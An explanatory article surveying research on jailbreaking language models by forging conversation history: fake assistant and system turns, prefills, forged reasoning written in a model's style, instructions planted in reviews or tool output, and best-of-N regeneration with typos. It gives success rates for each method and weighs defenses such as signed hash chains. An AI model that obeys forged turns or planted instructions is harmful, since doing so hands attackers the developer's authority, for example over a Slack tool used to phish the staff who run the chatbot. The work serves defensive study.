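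Their Dialogue Injection Attack has two versions. One effectively turns a prefill into a forged turn. It inserts a fake reply that begins to comply and breaks off, then a user message complaining that the assistant didn't finish. The other asks for a word-substitution exercise first, so that the harmful part comes later in the reply. Both versions also forge a system message and earlier exchanges in which the assistant promises not to refuse.

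With a single try at each AdvBench request, the unfinished reply succeeded 91% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and never on Llama-3.1-8B. The substitution exercise succeeded 29% of the time on Gemma, 65% on Llama and 53% on GPT-4o. With ten tries and a reworded request each time, the attack's success rate rose to 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o, according to a safety classifier.

The forged history contributed more to these results on some models than on others. On Llama-2-7B, the substitution attack's success rate fell from 47% to 11% when the researchers left out the forged bad answer and the request to try again. On Llama-3-8B, the same change lowered it only from 60% to 55%.

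Neither study shows how well imitation works on a real chat page. Both teams ran their experiments through APIs, although Wei and colleagues used only one user message to imitate a web user. A live product might filter the message, convert markers into ordinary characters, or check the output. When Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's own markers against GPT-3.5, the disguised requests succeeded only 61% of the time, mostly because OpenAI's API rejected messages containing reserved markers. With substitute markers, the requests succeeded 98% of the time on average.

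In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, a developer gave 100 forged exchanges to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before asking it questions from a test of hazardous biological knowledge. The model declined to answer 1.5% of the time when the exchanges used the API's real user and assistant roles, and every time when they used plain-text labels instead. In earlier trials, it had sometimes replied that it could see the user was trying to trick it. This was one person's test of a model that is now old, but the large gap suggests that training against imitated labels can do almost nothing to stop an attacker with API access.

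### Why imitation still works on newer models

A model that resists plain labels may not resist subtler imitations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a classifier to predict the label from a model's internal state. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only how a label changes that state. They then put real users' messages under the label for tool output. On four open-weight models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text was the user's.

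The same team also forged the model's private reasoning, writing it in the target model's style and placing it in the user's message. On 313 harmful requests, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and the company's two open-weight models, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time.

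Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But rephrasing the arguments without the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. A model that was weighing the arguments should have been affected more by their plausibility than by their style.

This helps explain how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could refuse every question after plain-text labels while other imitations keep working. A company can train its model to recognize a known format, but attackers can change it. Ye and colleagues only studied the internal state of models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how far their explanation applies to the largest models.

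Outsiders can use the same weakness by planting text in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. *ChatInject* (2025) tested this with a fake persuasive conversation, which succeeded 13.8% of the time on average in plain text and 45.6% when formatted with the model's own turn markers. The markers helped little on Grok-2, whose format separates roles only weakly, so a format that makes roles clear to a model also seems to make them easier to imitate.

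### Website chatbots that trust the visitor's browser

Eight of the 17 chatbot plugins studied by Kaya and colleagues trusted the message history sent back by the visitor's browser. This let ordinary website visitors write the model's earlier replies, which normally only developers can do. The team found the plugins by searching WordPress's plugin directory and comparisons of commercial products. It found code from the 17 plugins on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 snapshot of the public web, but only 125 of 200 randomly chosen sites had a chatbot that answered questions.

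All eight vulnerable plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the forgeries to the site's owner in its dashboard. Two plugins accounted for about 6,400 of the roughly 8,000 affected sites.

The researchers tried to extract the system prompts of 300 chatbots on real sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged assistant message on 55%, and a forged system message on 56%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 73%. This comparison overstates the effect of forgery, because the forged messages also instructed the chatbot to reveal its prompt, and the plain request was sent without that instruction. Most of the prompts also contained little secret information, since 76% were minor variations on stock templates.

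The team's laboratory experiments were fairer because they gave the ordinary user the same adversarial instructions. The researchers built a chatbot for a company that sells water bottles and set three goals: make it reveal its system prompt, write code, and post an attacker's link in a Slack channel visible to the whole staff. They tested 11 models, running each combination ten times. The table gives the success rates for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted extra system messages.

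| Attacker's goal | Developer's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Few limits | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| | Stay in role | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Stay in role, no coding | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Few limits | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| | Stay in role | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Stay in role, no coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
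| Post the attacker's link | Few limits | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| | Stay in role | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| | Stay in role, no coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

Kaya and colleagues summarize the effect as a three- to eightfold increase in an attacker's ability to make the model do unintended things, such as write code. But the increase can't be a fixed multiple, because many of the rates for ordinary users are zero.

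The effect of forgery also varied between companies. Claude Sonnet 4 never posted the link for an ordinary user but did so in all 30 runs with a forged assistant message. The three Gemini models posted it in every run even for an ordinary user, so forgery could not raise the rate. Stricter system prompts made it harder to get code out of the OpenAI models but did not protect the Slack tool.

The harm here differs from that of a typical jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't object to its models writing a short Python program, but the shop pays for the chatbot, and the researchers cite cases of criminals hijacking AI services and reselling access. The Slack attack is more serious because it uses a customer-service tool to send phishing links to the company's staff.

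### Orders in the developer's name

A forged system message gives the model instructions from the party it has learned to obey first, whereas a forged assistant message only gives it a precedent. The developer's real system prompt stays in the conversation, but the attacker's instructions now have the same rank. In every row of the table, forged system messages worked better than forged assistant messages. Gemini also accepted far more planted falsehoods when they appeared in system messages than when they appeared in its own earlier replies.

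Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models' training. Companies teach models to respect the ranking with examples in which a user tries to override the system message and the model refuses. A visitor who changes one label from "user" to "system" moves the same words to the top of the ranking, a case those examples don't cover. The model may have learned to resist the words when they come from a user, but little in its training would make it resist them from a developer.

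Forged system messages don't always work better than forged assistant messages. On the live sites, the two did equally well. In one set of runs with GPT-4.1, the forged assistant message got the link posted ten times out of ten and the forged system message never did. Ye and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that text registered less as system text the later it came in a conversation, and that adding system labels partway through made no difference. A late system message may therefore not always have the authority its label implies.

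When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's and Google's models accepted only one system message, so a plugin that forwarded a second one usually got an error. Anthropic's newer models accept more than one, so a plugin that forwards unchecked history to them could give visitors the developer's authority.

Some plugins also put outsiders' text in trusted roles, even when no one alters a web request. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the website, including customer reviews. Seven insert this text as system messages, and four insert it as the assistant's own words. In a random sample of 100 online shops using the most popular plugin, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from customers' reviews. An attacker could therefore get instructions into a trusted role by posting a review. In the team's experiments, attacks succeeded least often when such text was labeled as tool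 output, and up to five times as often when it was placed elsewhere.

The researchers reported the history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular one had moved message handling to its servers and tightened its default system prompts, which fixed the flaw for about half of the affected sites. The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the flaw but left it in place, explaining that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. Rejecting the message instead would presumably require a way to distinguish an attacker's changes from those customers make on purpose. The makers of the other plugins either didn't reply or hadn't fixed the flaw by the time the study came out.

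## Can an altered conversation history be detected?

A forged turn works only if both the model and the software around it accept the history as real. The model might detect that a reply is unlike anything it would write, but in tests, models detect only some forgeries. The provider's server might compare the history with a record of what the model produced. It can catch any change to a conversation it has signed or stored, but a strict check also blocks legitimate edits by developers.

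### Whether the model notices

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can distinguish their own earlier output from text that somebody inserted or edited. They call this ability prefill awareness, though it covers forged turns as well as prefills. Their main concern is safety testing. Evaluators often write part of a model's output to see what it does next, and the results are less informative if the model can tell that it didn't write that part.

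The ability is hard to measure with harmful text, because a model may deny writing a harmful message simply because it is harmful. The researchers therefore used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 of these, with seven rewordings each, and kept only those on which the model under test gave the same answer all seven times. Then they inserted text that argued for one of the two options.

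The researchers tampered with the conversation in three ways: prefilling the start of the model's reasoning, prefilling about the first 25 words of its answer, or forging a complete earlier turn stating a position, followed by a user message asking for one final answer. Some commercial models don't accept prefilled reasoning, so the researchers put it between tags in the visible reply instead, which they admit is an imperfect substitute.

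Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model afterward whether its earlier messages were its own, and made it answer without reasoning first. They counted a model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it mentioned tampering.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged insertions that opposed its preferences at rates ranging from 9% for forged turns to 35% for prefilled reasoning, and it never flagged an untouched conversation. Forged turns, the hardest to notice, are also the attack that developers can still use on newer Claude models.

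Across models, detection accuracy had almost no correlation with resistance (0.08). With forged turns, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without flagging anything in 28% of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in 4%. With prefilled answers, it resisted without flagging anything in 12% of cases, and flagged the text but still complied in 28%. A provider worried about jailbreaks should care more about resistance, since detecting a forgery doesn't protect anyone if the model complies anyway.

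Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but didn't consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on what the text argued for. In all eight models, the odds of resisting were at least 6.5 times as high when the text opposed the model's usual choice as when it supported it. An attacker can exploit detection's reliance on style, because insertions that imitated the model's own replies were harder to detect. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning also worked far better when it was written in the target model's style.

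Better prompting improves detection, and with the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the tampered reasoning. Warning models about possible tampering before they replied increased both detection and resistance, but it also caused false alarms in untouched conversations. Even a reliable detector wouldn't fully solve the provider's problem, because developers also write sample replies for legitimate reasons, and the model can't determine a reply's purpose from the text alone.

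In another of the paper's tests, Opus 4.5 was given transcripts in which the assistant had already taken seriously misaligned actions, and it said that 88% of them were not its own. This result lacks a control, so a model that disowned all bad behavior, whoever was responsible, could score just as well. Measuring how often Opus 4.5 wrongly disowns its own misconduct would require transcripts in which it had itself behaved that badly, and those are hard to obtain.

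On ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every transcript, including most of its own successful ones, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the task had succeeded. In one batch, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

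For a fairer comparison, the team gave 14 models the same conversations, some with an assistant turn replaced by foreign text. Opus 4.6 did best when asked about the turns, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the user just asked the models to continue, they almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one example, the assistant had apparently boasted of committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said it would not have written those replies.

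### What a signature can prove

Software can detect changes more reliably by comparing the history with a stored record. The simplest design keeps the whole conversation on the server and accepts only the new message from the user, so the user's browser has no assistant turns to rewrite. The maker of the most popular chatbot plugin fixed the plugin's flaw in roughly this way.

Storing conversations on the server doesn't prevent altered histories if the interface also lets callers insert assistant messages, as OpenAI's does. It also requires the provider to keep many private conversations. In its trial of server-held conversations, Anthropic deletes each one within an hour of its last use. A developer who returns the next day presumably has to send the history again, and the server has to accept it without verification.

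Alternatively, the client can keep the history and the server can sign it. The server first runs the history through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The server then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint, and nobody without the key can produce a valid signature.

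Consider the dinner conversation again. Let *m*₁ be the request for a vegetarian dinner for four, *m*₂ the assistant's suggestion of mushroom risotto, and *m*₃ the question about how long it takes. After writing the suggestion, the server computes

*h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ user ‖ *m*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ assistant ‖ *m*₂)

*s*₂ = Sign(*K*, *h*₂)

where *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, *K* is the secret key, and *h*₀ is a starting value that identifies the conversation and its system prompt. The server returns *m*₂ together with the signature *s*₂. To ask about the cooking time, the client sends *m*₁, *m*₂, *s*₂ and the new message *m*₃. The server recomputes *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the text it received and checks them against *s*₂. If they match, it passes the conversation to the model, and afterward it signs a longer chain that includes *m*₃ and the new reply.

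If the client changes "risotto" to "lasagne", *h*₂ changes and the old signature no longer matches. Changing "four" to "forty" in the first message also invalidates the signature, because *h*₁ changes and *h*₂ depends on it. The server can then reject the request before the model reads any of it.

Signing each reply separately would be weaker than linking the hashes, which ties each reply to the messages before it. With separate signatures, a client could take a reply in which the model agreed to explain something about risotto and place it after a question about explosives. The signature would still be valid because it would cover only the words of the reply.

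Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a chain like this for AI agents. Each new hash depends on the previous one, on the signature that authorized the agent's latest step, and on the result of that step. They also number each state of the conversation and reject any request that doesn't carry the current number. Old signatures don't expire by themselves, so without this check a client could save *s*₂, read the answer to *m*₃, then go back and send a different third message with the same valid signature.

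That would be a replay attack on an agent that makes payments, but in a chat app it is an ordinary branch. A server that accepts only the latest number blocks both. It also has to store that number for every conversation, which loses some of the convenience of a stateless API. Rajagopalan and Rao report catching every attack in their tests with no false alarms. They built the system on a platform from MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works.

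A valid signature on the risotto conversation proves that the server signed these words, with these labels, in this order, but not that the recipe is right or that the model should have answered. If a user talks the model into a harmful reply, the server signs that reply too. If a user's message contains an imitation turn, the server signs it as part of that message, and the model may still mistake it for real history. The same goes for hidden instructions in a web page that the assistant reads.

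### What the tests of integrity checks cover

In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) followed up their earlier work on planted falsehoods with a standard set of tests for defenses like these. They tested eight kinds of defense in 3,249 sessions with models from three families. Comparing hashes caught all 126 changes to stored history on each model, with no false alarms.

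This result follows almost directly from the mathematics, because any changed byte changes the hash and the model plays no part in the comparison. The test confirms that the software works, but repeating it on three models adds little.

The tests also assume that the program that assembles the conversation and stores the hashes can be trusted. That assumption fits an online shop whose message database an intruder has broken into, but not a developer who attacks a model through their own account, because the developer runs that program. In that case the model's provider would have to do the checking.

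The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model adopted a false statement, so they didn't test whether hashing prevents jailbreaks. In their earlier study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rarely adopted falsehoods planted in its own past replies, so hash checks work perfectly against an attack that already rarely worked on this model. Hash checks might be more useful against a forged offer to help, like the one in Microsoft's attack.

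The researchers argue informally that no outside filter can catch every harmful instruction in the current message without also blocking some legitimate ones. Standard filters that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. Filters that consider where an instruction came from stopped the recognizable commands without blocking harmless sessions. But when the researchers reworded the commands to remove the telltale phrasing, the models adopted the falsehood 48% to 50% of the time, about as often as with no defense.

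None of the checks detected the attack when the researchers split a false claim into several pieces that each looked harmless. A check that examines one piece at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. The pieces didn't always persuade the model, though, and their effect depended on the model and on how the researchers divided the claim.

### Anthropic's check on Claude's reasoning

Anthropic already runs a check similar to the signed chain, but it protects Claude's reasoning, and most of the visible conversation can still be forged.

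When Claude reasons before replying, the API returns a thinking block. Developers see at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. The block's signature field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the next request so that Claude can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block.

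The newer prefix check also verifies what comes before the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, a block is valid only if the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message are the same as when Claude produced it. If any of these has changed, the API returns an error by default. Developers can have it drop the failing block and every later thinking block instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

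On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic enforces this by default only for accounts created since August 31, 2026. It enforces this for every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, and plans to do the same on future models.

Anthropic's support article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says the company wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Stopping jailbreaks isn't the purpose. A user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

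In the dinner example, suppose Claude reasoned after the request for dinner and before suggesting risotto. If the developer changes "four" to "forty" and sends the reasoning block back, the check fails. If the developer changes only "risotto" to "lasagne", the block should still be valid under the documented rule, because nothing before it has changed. Once Claude has also reasoned about the cooking time, changing the suggestion would invalidate that newer block, because the suggestion comes before it.

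A developer can also avoid the check by sending no thinking blocks. Outside exchanges where Claude is using tools, Anthropic lets developers omit the reasoning from earlier turns, and on its newer models an assistant turn doesn't have to begin with any. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says developers can strip the thinking blocks and try again if a request fails. One of the guide's sample requests includes an earlier assistant reply as plain text with no reasoning.

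Models that run the check still accept assistant turns that Claude didn't write. A developer can add a reply from another company's model to the end of the conversation as plain text without invalidating Claude's earlier thinking. The Context Compliance Attack needs no thinking blocks, so the check would not stop it, though the documentation doesn't show how often the attack would succeed on the newest models.

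The check prevents a subtler forgery, in which someone reuses real reasoning from one conversation to support a request in another. It doesn't cover forged reasoning written as ordinary text in the user's message, which Ye and colleagues used.

Anthropic also couldn't treat missing reasoning as a sign of forgery, because Claude skips reasoning on some easy questions and the API removes it in several ordinary situations, such as when a conversation moves to a model that can't read it. To detect forged replies that have no reasoning attached, Anthropic would have to sign the visible replies as well and reject any without a signature.

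### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also return encrypted reasoning to developers, and in July 2026 neither tied it to a particular conversation. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested services from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The encryption kept callers from altering a block of reasoning, but they could reorder intact blocks or reuse them in another session or from another account. The researchers used this to recover reasoning that the companies meant to hide.

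Each company appeared to use a single key for all its reasoning blocks, though none had published how its system worked. Every Gemini model tested accepted reasoning from all the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning from earlier generations, but the older GPT-5 accepted only its own. Like a separate signature on each reply, these protections showed that the company's model had produced the reasoning, but not what the model had been responding to.

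They didn't authenticate the visible assistant text either. All the Gemini models tested accepted a prefilled reply, and OpenAI lets developers supply assistant messages. Either company may have tightened its handling of reasoning since July.

### What strict checking costs honest users

Panfilov and colleagues point out that reusable reasoning blocks make ordinary work easier. Developers can edit a history, shorten it when it gets too long, or move a conversation to a cheaper model without losing the reasoning so far. A check that ties everything to an exact transcript interferes with all three. The table shows how a full signed chain and Anthropic's narrower check would treat common changes. The entries for Anthropic are inferred from its documentation, not from tests.

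| What the caller does | Signed chain of every turn | Anthropic's prefix check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites an old message and keeps the later reasoning | Rejects it | Returns an error or drops the reasoning |
| Rewrites an old message and leaves out the reasoning | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Branches from an earlier turn | Accepts it, unless the server allows only the latest state | Accepts it |
| Replaces old turns with a summary but keeps recent reasoning | Rejects it | Returns an error or drops the reasoning |
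| Adds a reply from another company's model | Rejects it, unless the server signs it | Accepts it |
| Imitates an assistant turn inside a user message | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Branching works under both designs because a branch leaves everything before the split unchanged. Shortening the history causes more trouble. When a long conversation approaches the model's limit, many programs use compaction, which replaces the early part with a summary and keeps the recent turns word for word. Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason developers have to change their code.

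OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, lists other practices that fail the check. Some programs insert a reminder for one turn and then delete it, and others rewrite the system prompt mid-task. A program that sends only a summary and the new question avoids this problem because it sends back no old reasoning. Through OpenRouter, the same edit may succeed or fail depending on which provider handles the request.

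Anthropic has built replacements for the most common edits. It offers compaction on its own servers, lets developers add or remove tools without changing earlier turns, and supports reminders that stay in the stored history but that Claude sees for only one turn. These replacements also save developers money, because Anthropic charges less for text it has already processed and can reuse. Developers who drop the failing reasoning instead may pay for many more output tokens, because Claude works things out again. Anthropic recommends dropping reasoning only as a temporary measure.

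When a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API leaves out Fable's reasoning because Opus can't read it, then restores it if the conversation returns to Fable. Reasoning is also lost when Fable refuses a request and another model takes over. For several of the newest models, reasoning can be used only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This protects people who publish their transcripts without knowing what the encrypted part contains, but a developer who moves to an unlinked account loses the reasoning.

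Signatures can also fail for reasons unrelated to tampering. On January 23, months before the prefix check, the API rejected signatures on thinking blocks when customers moved conversations between platforms, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Until it had a fix, Anthropic advised customers not to mix requests through its own service with those through Amazon's and Google's.

After a prompt injection, deleting the injected text from the visible history may leave copies behind, because Claude may have repeated it in reasoning that the developer can't read. Anthropic therefore tells developers to also remove every thinking block that follows the text's first appearance. Developers in this position have an honest reason to edit the history, but a strict chain would block the edit unless the server signed the cleaned version.

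### Signing a conversation that has branches

A signed record can cover a conversation with several branches. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Verifiable Conversation Transcript, which treats regeneration, editing and branching as normal events. It was designed for courts and auditors. Chat records have already appeared in criminal and civil cases, and courts currently have to rely on the company's logs, a seized device or somebody's admission to know that a record is genuine.

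The system hashes each question and its answer together with the hash of the previous pair. When a user regenerates a reply or edits an old question, the system starts a new chain from that point and keeps the old one. It then combines the final hashes of all the chains in a Merkle tree, which hashes items together in stages until a single value remains, so a change to any item changes that value. A second tree combines all the user's conversations into one value for the account, which both the user and the company sign.

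The second signature protects against a company altering its own records, which the prefix check does not cover. Neither side can change the history later without the other's signature, and neither can easily deny having agreed to it. The user's devices also compare the signed values they have received, so a company that showed one history to a phone and another to a laptop would leave evidence. Someone who shares part of a conversation can attach a separate signed chain so that the recipient can check the excerpt without trusting the company's website.

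The overhead looks small. In a Python prototype, the cryptographic steps took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and the extra data increased storage by 0.9% for a record with 21 KB of text. Deletion is more awkward because the system replaces a deleted conversation's entry with a marker that preserves cryptographic evidence of the earlier state. The evidence doesn't reveal the text, but someone who had kept a copy of the text could presumably use the evidence to show that the conversation took place, which some users would not want.

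A provider could in principle require a record like this before passing a history to its model. Users could still branch and edit as they do now, but the signed tree would exclude any reply the model never gave. Developers would still need a way to get summaries, sample replies and other companies' answers signed. If the provider signed these on request, it would again be accepting assistant text that its model didn't write, though it could at least label that text as the developer's.

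## How much does regenerating a reply help an attacker?

Signing a transcript doesn't stop an attacker from regenerating a reply, because the server still receives exactly the text it signed. How much regenerating helps depends on how often the model complies with that text and how many replies the attacker can get.

### Where the randomness comes from

At each position in a reply, the model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵥ. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

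*P*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model starts with either a word of refusal, 98% of the time, or a word of agreement, 2% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, the chance of agreement falls to 0.04%. At *T* = 2, it rises to 12.5%. At *T* = 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so regenerating should return the same refusal every time.

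### From one try to many

Regeneration leaves the earlier refusal out of the text, so the model writes each new reply from the same context, with the same probability *p* of giving the attacker what they want. The probability that at least one of *N* replies succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.02, this is about 64% for 50 replies, and it first exceeds 50% at the 35th. A model that refuses 98% of the time may look safe when tested with a single reply, but it offers little protection against an attacker who regenerates many times.

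The formula applies to one request with a fixed *p*. When *p* varies across the requests in a benchmark, putting the average into the formula overestimates the success rate over several tries. Suppose half of the requests have *p* = 0.1 and the other half have *p* = 0.001. Fifty tries succeed on 99.5% of the easy requests and 4.9% of the hard ones, or about 52% overall. The average *p* is 0.0505, for which the formula gives about 92.5%. This estimate is too high because most of the successful replies are to easy requests, and an attacker needs only one per request.

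After that, more tries help only with the hard half. In this example, 500 tries raise the overall rate to 70%, and reaching 99% takes about 3,900.

Real requests come in many degrees of difficulty, which gives the curve a different shape. For a single request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially. But if the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of total failure is

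∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*N* d*p* = 1 / (*N* + 1)

Nine tries leave 10% of the requests unanswered, and 99 tries leave 1%. If every request had *p* = 0.5, nine tries would leave only 0.2%. The curve here is close to a power law, meaning that failures fall in proportion to a fixed power of *N*, in this case about one. More generally, if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), failures eventually fall as *N*^(−*b*). A benchmark with more requests that the model almost never answers has a smaller *b*, so the attacker progresses more slowly.

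### Ten thousand tries with random typos

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reported curves like this for commercial models. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent each one up to 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Each time, they changed the text in a new way by scrambling letters, randomly changing capitals and altering characters. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people reviewed every reply it flagged. A reply counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

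Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. When each try used a damaged version of the request, it complied with 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 tries, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000.

Some requests were harder for Claude than others. Claude gave a harmful answer to 41% of them within 100 tries. If all the requests had been equally hard, that rate would have reached 99.5% after 1,000 tries, but 22% still had no harmful answer after 10,000. The requests that took the most tries on one model usually took many on the others too, so difficulty seemed to depend partly on the request itself.

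The researchers fitted their results with

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so this is a power law of the kind described above. Claude's rates at 100 and 10,000 tries imply a *b* of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many tries reduce −log(ASR) by a little less than half. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

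The prompt changed on every try, so this wasn't pure regeneration. For comparison, the team sent each original request 500 times unchanged. On the three leading models, the damaged prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unchanged ones, which implies a success rate of roughly 2.5% to 19% for plain repetition.

Repeating an unchanged request at temperature zero barely improved on asking once. The small gains were possible because commercial APIs can give different replies to the same request even at that setting. Damaged prompts still worked at temperature zero because each one gives the model a different input and therefore different scores. Their success rate after 10,000 tries was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

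When Hughes and colleagues took damaged prompts that had worked once and sent each one another 100 times at a temperature of 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. Both rates are far higher than those for the plain requests. Changing the prompt can therefore raise *p*, the chance that any one reply is harmful, while regenerating only gives the attacker more draws at the same *p*.

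Retries can also make a weak attack much stronger. The team put 100 forged exchanges, in which the assistant complied with harmful requests, before the real request. By itself, this worked on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random damage to the prompt, it cut the tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### The dispute over the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. In this account, each request has a barrier *E*, with *p* = *e*^(−*E*), and the barriers follow a bell curve across requests. This gives fewer requests with an extremely small *p* than a power law requires, so failures fall faster and faster as the number of tries grows.

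Biroli tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and it didn't level off. Part of the early rise may come from a difference in measurement, because Biroli tracked the failure rate and Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR). If their equation held exactly, the failure rate's exponent would also rise at first, but it would then settle at *b*.

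Predicting a large experiment from a small one is a better test. Using at most 100 variations per request, Biroli's model predicted the failure rates at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. A fixed power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually drops exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the benchmark's limited number of requests. Once the attacker has answers to nearly all the other requests, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve, and the curve for any single request is exponential. As this explanation predicts, the drop came later in larger random subsets of the benchmark.

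If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate how often an attacker succeeds after many tries. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly in the attacker's favor. These results hint that Biroli is right, but Biroli tested no commercial models and set the noise so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of tries. In both accounts, requests differ enormously in difficulty, and neither account predicts a ceiling on the success rate.

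Under the stricter ways of judging, as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded. An experiment can't prove that *p* is zero for these requests, because even if 10,000 independent tries all fail, *p* could still be as high as about 0.03%.

Biroli also varied the number of replies drawn from each version of a prompt, which is closer to what a user does with a regenerate button. At first, another reply to the same version helps as much as a new version. Later it helps less, because a version with a very low *p* is unlikely to work even after many retries. In Biroli's fits, this change comes at roughly two replies for Llama-3.1-8B, six for a small Qwen model and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. These are rough figures for small models under artificial noise, but they help explain why plain repetition did so much worse than damaged prompts in the earlier study.

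### More tries also mean more mistakes by the judge

The repeated-tries formula applies to the judge's errors too. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals as successes. If researchers try each request 100 times and count the attack as successful when any reply is flagged, they will report an attack success rate of about 63%.

In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 50 AdvBench requests, keeping the wording of each request the same. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama. The share of requests with at least one successful reply was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, 50% according to a larger language model with a stricter scoring guide, and about 42% according to an informal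 reading by one of the researchers.

Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The phrase check also made translation look like the best jailbreak in the same study. It counted 96% of requests in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic as successful, while the stricter judge counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring just translated the request back into English.

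The 100% figure is therefore not a credible measure of harmful help, but the lower figures are still worrying. When the researchers asked Llama 2 each question once, none of the three automated judges found any successes. If every request had the same odds, compliance in 0.54% of replies would produce a 42% success rate after 100 tries. At that rate, a single round of 50 questions would usually show no successes.

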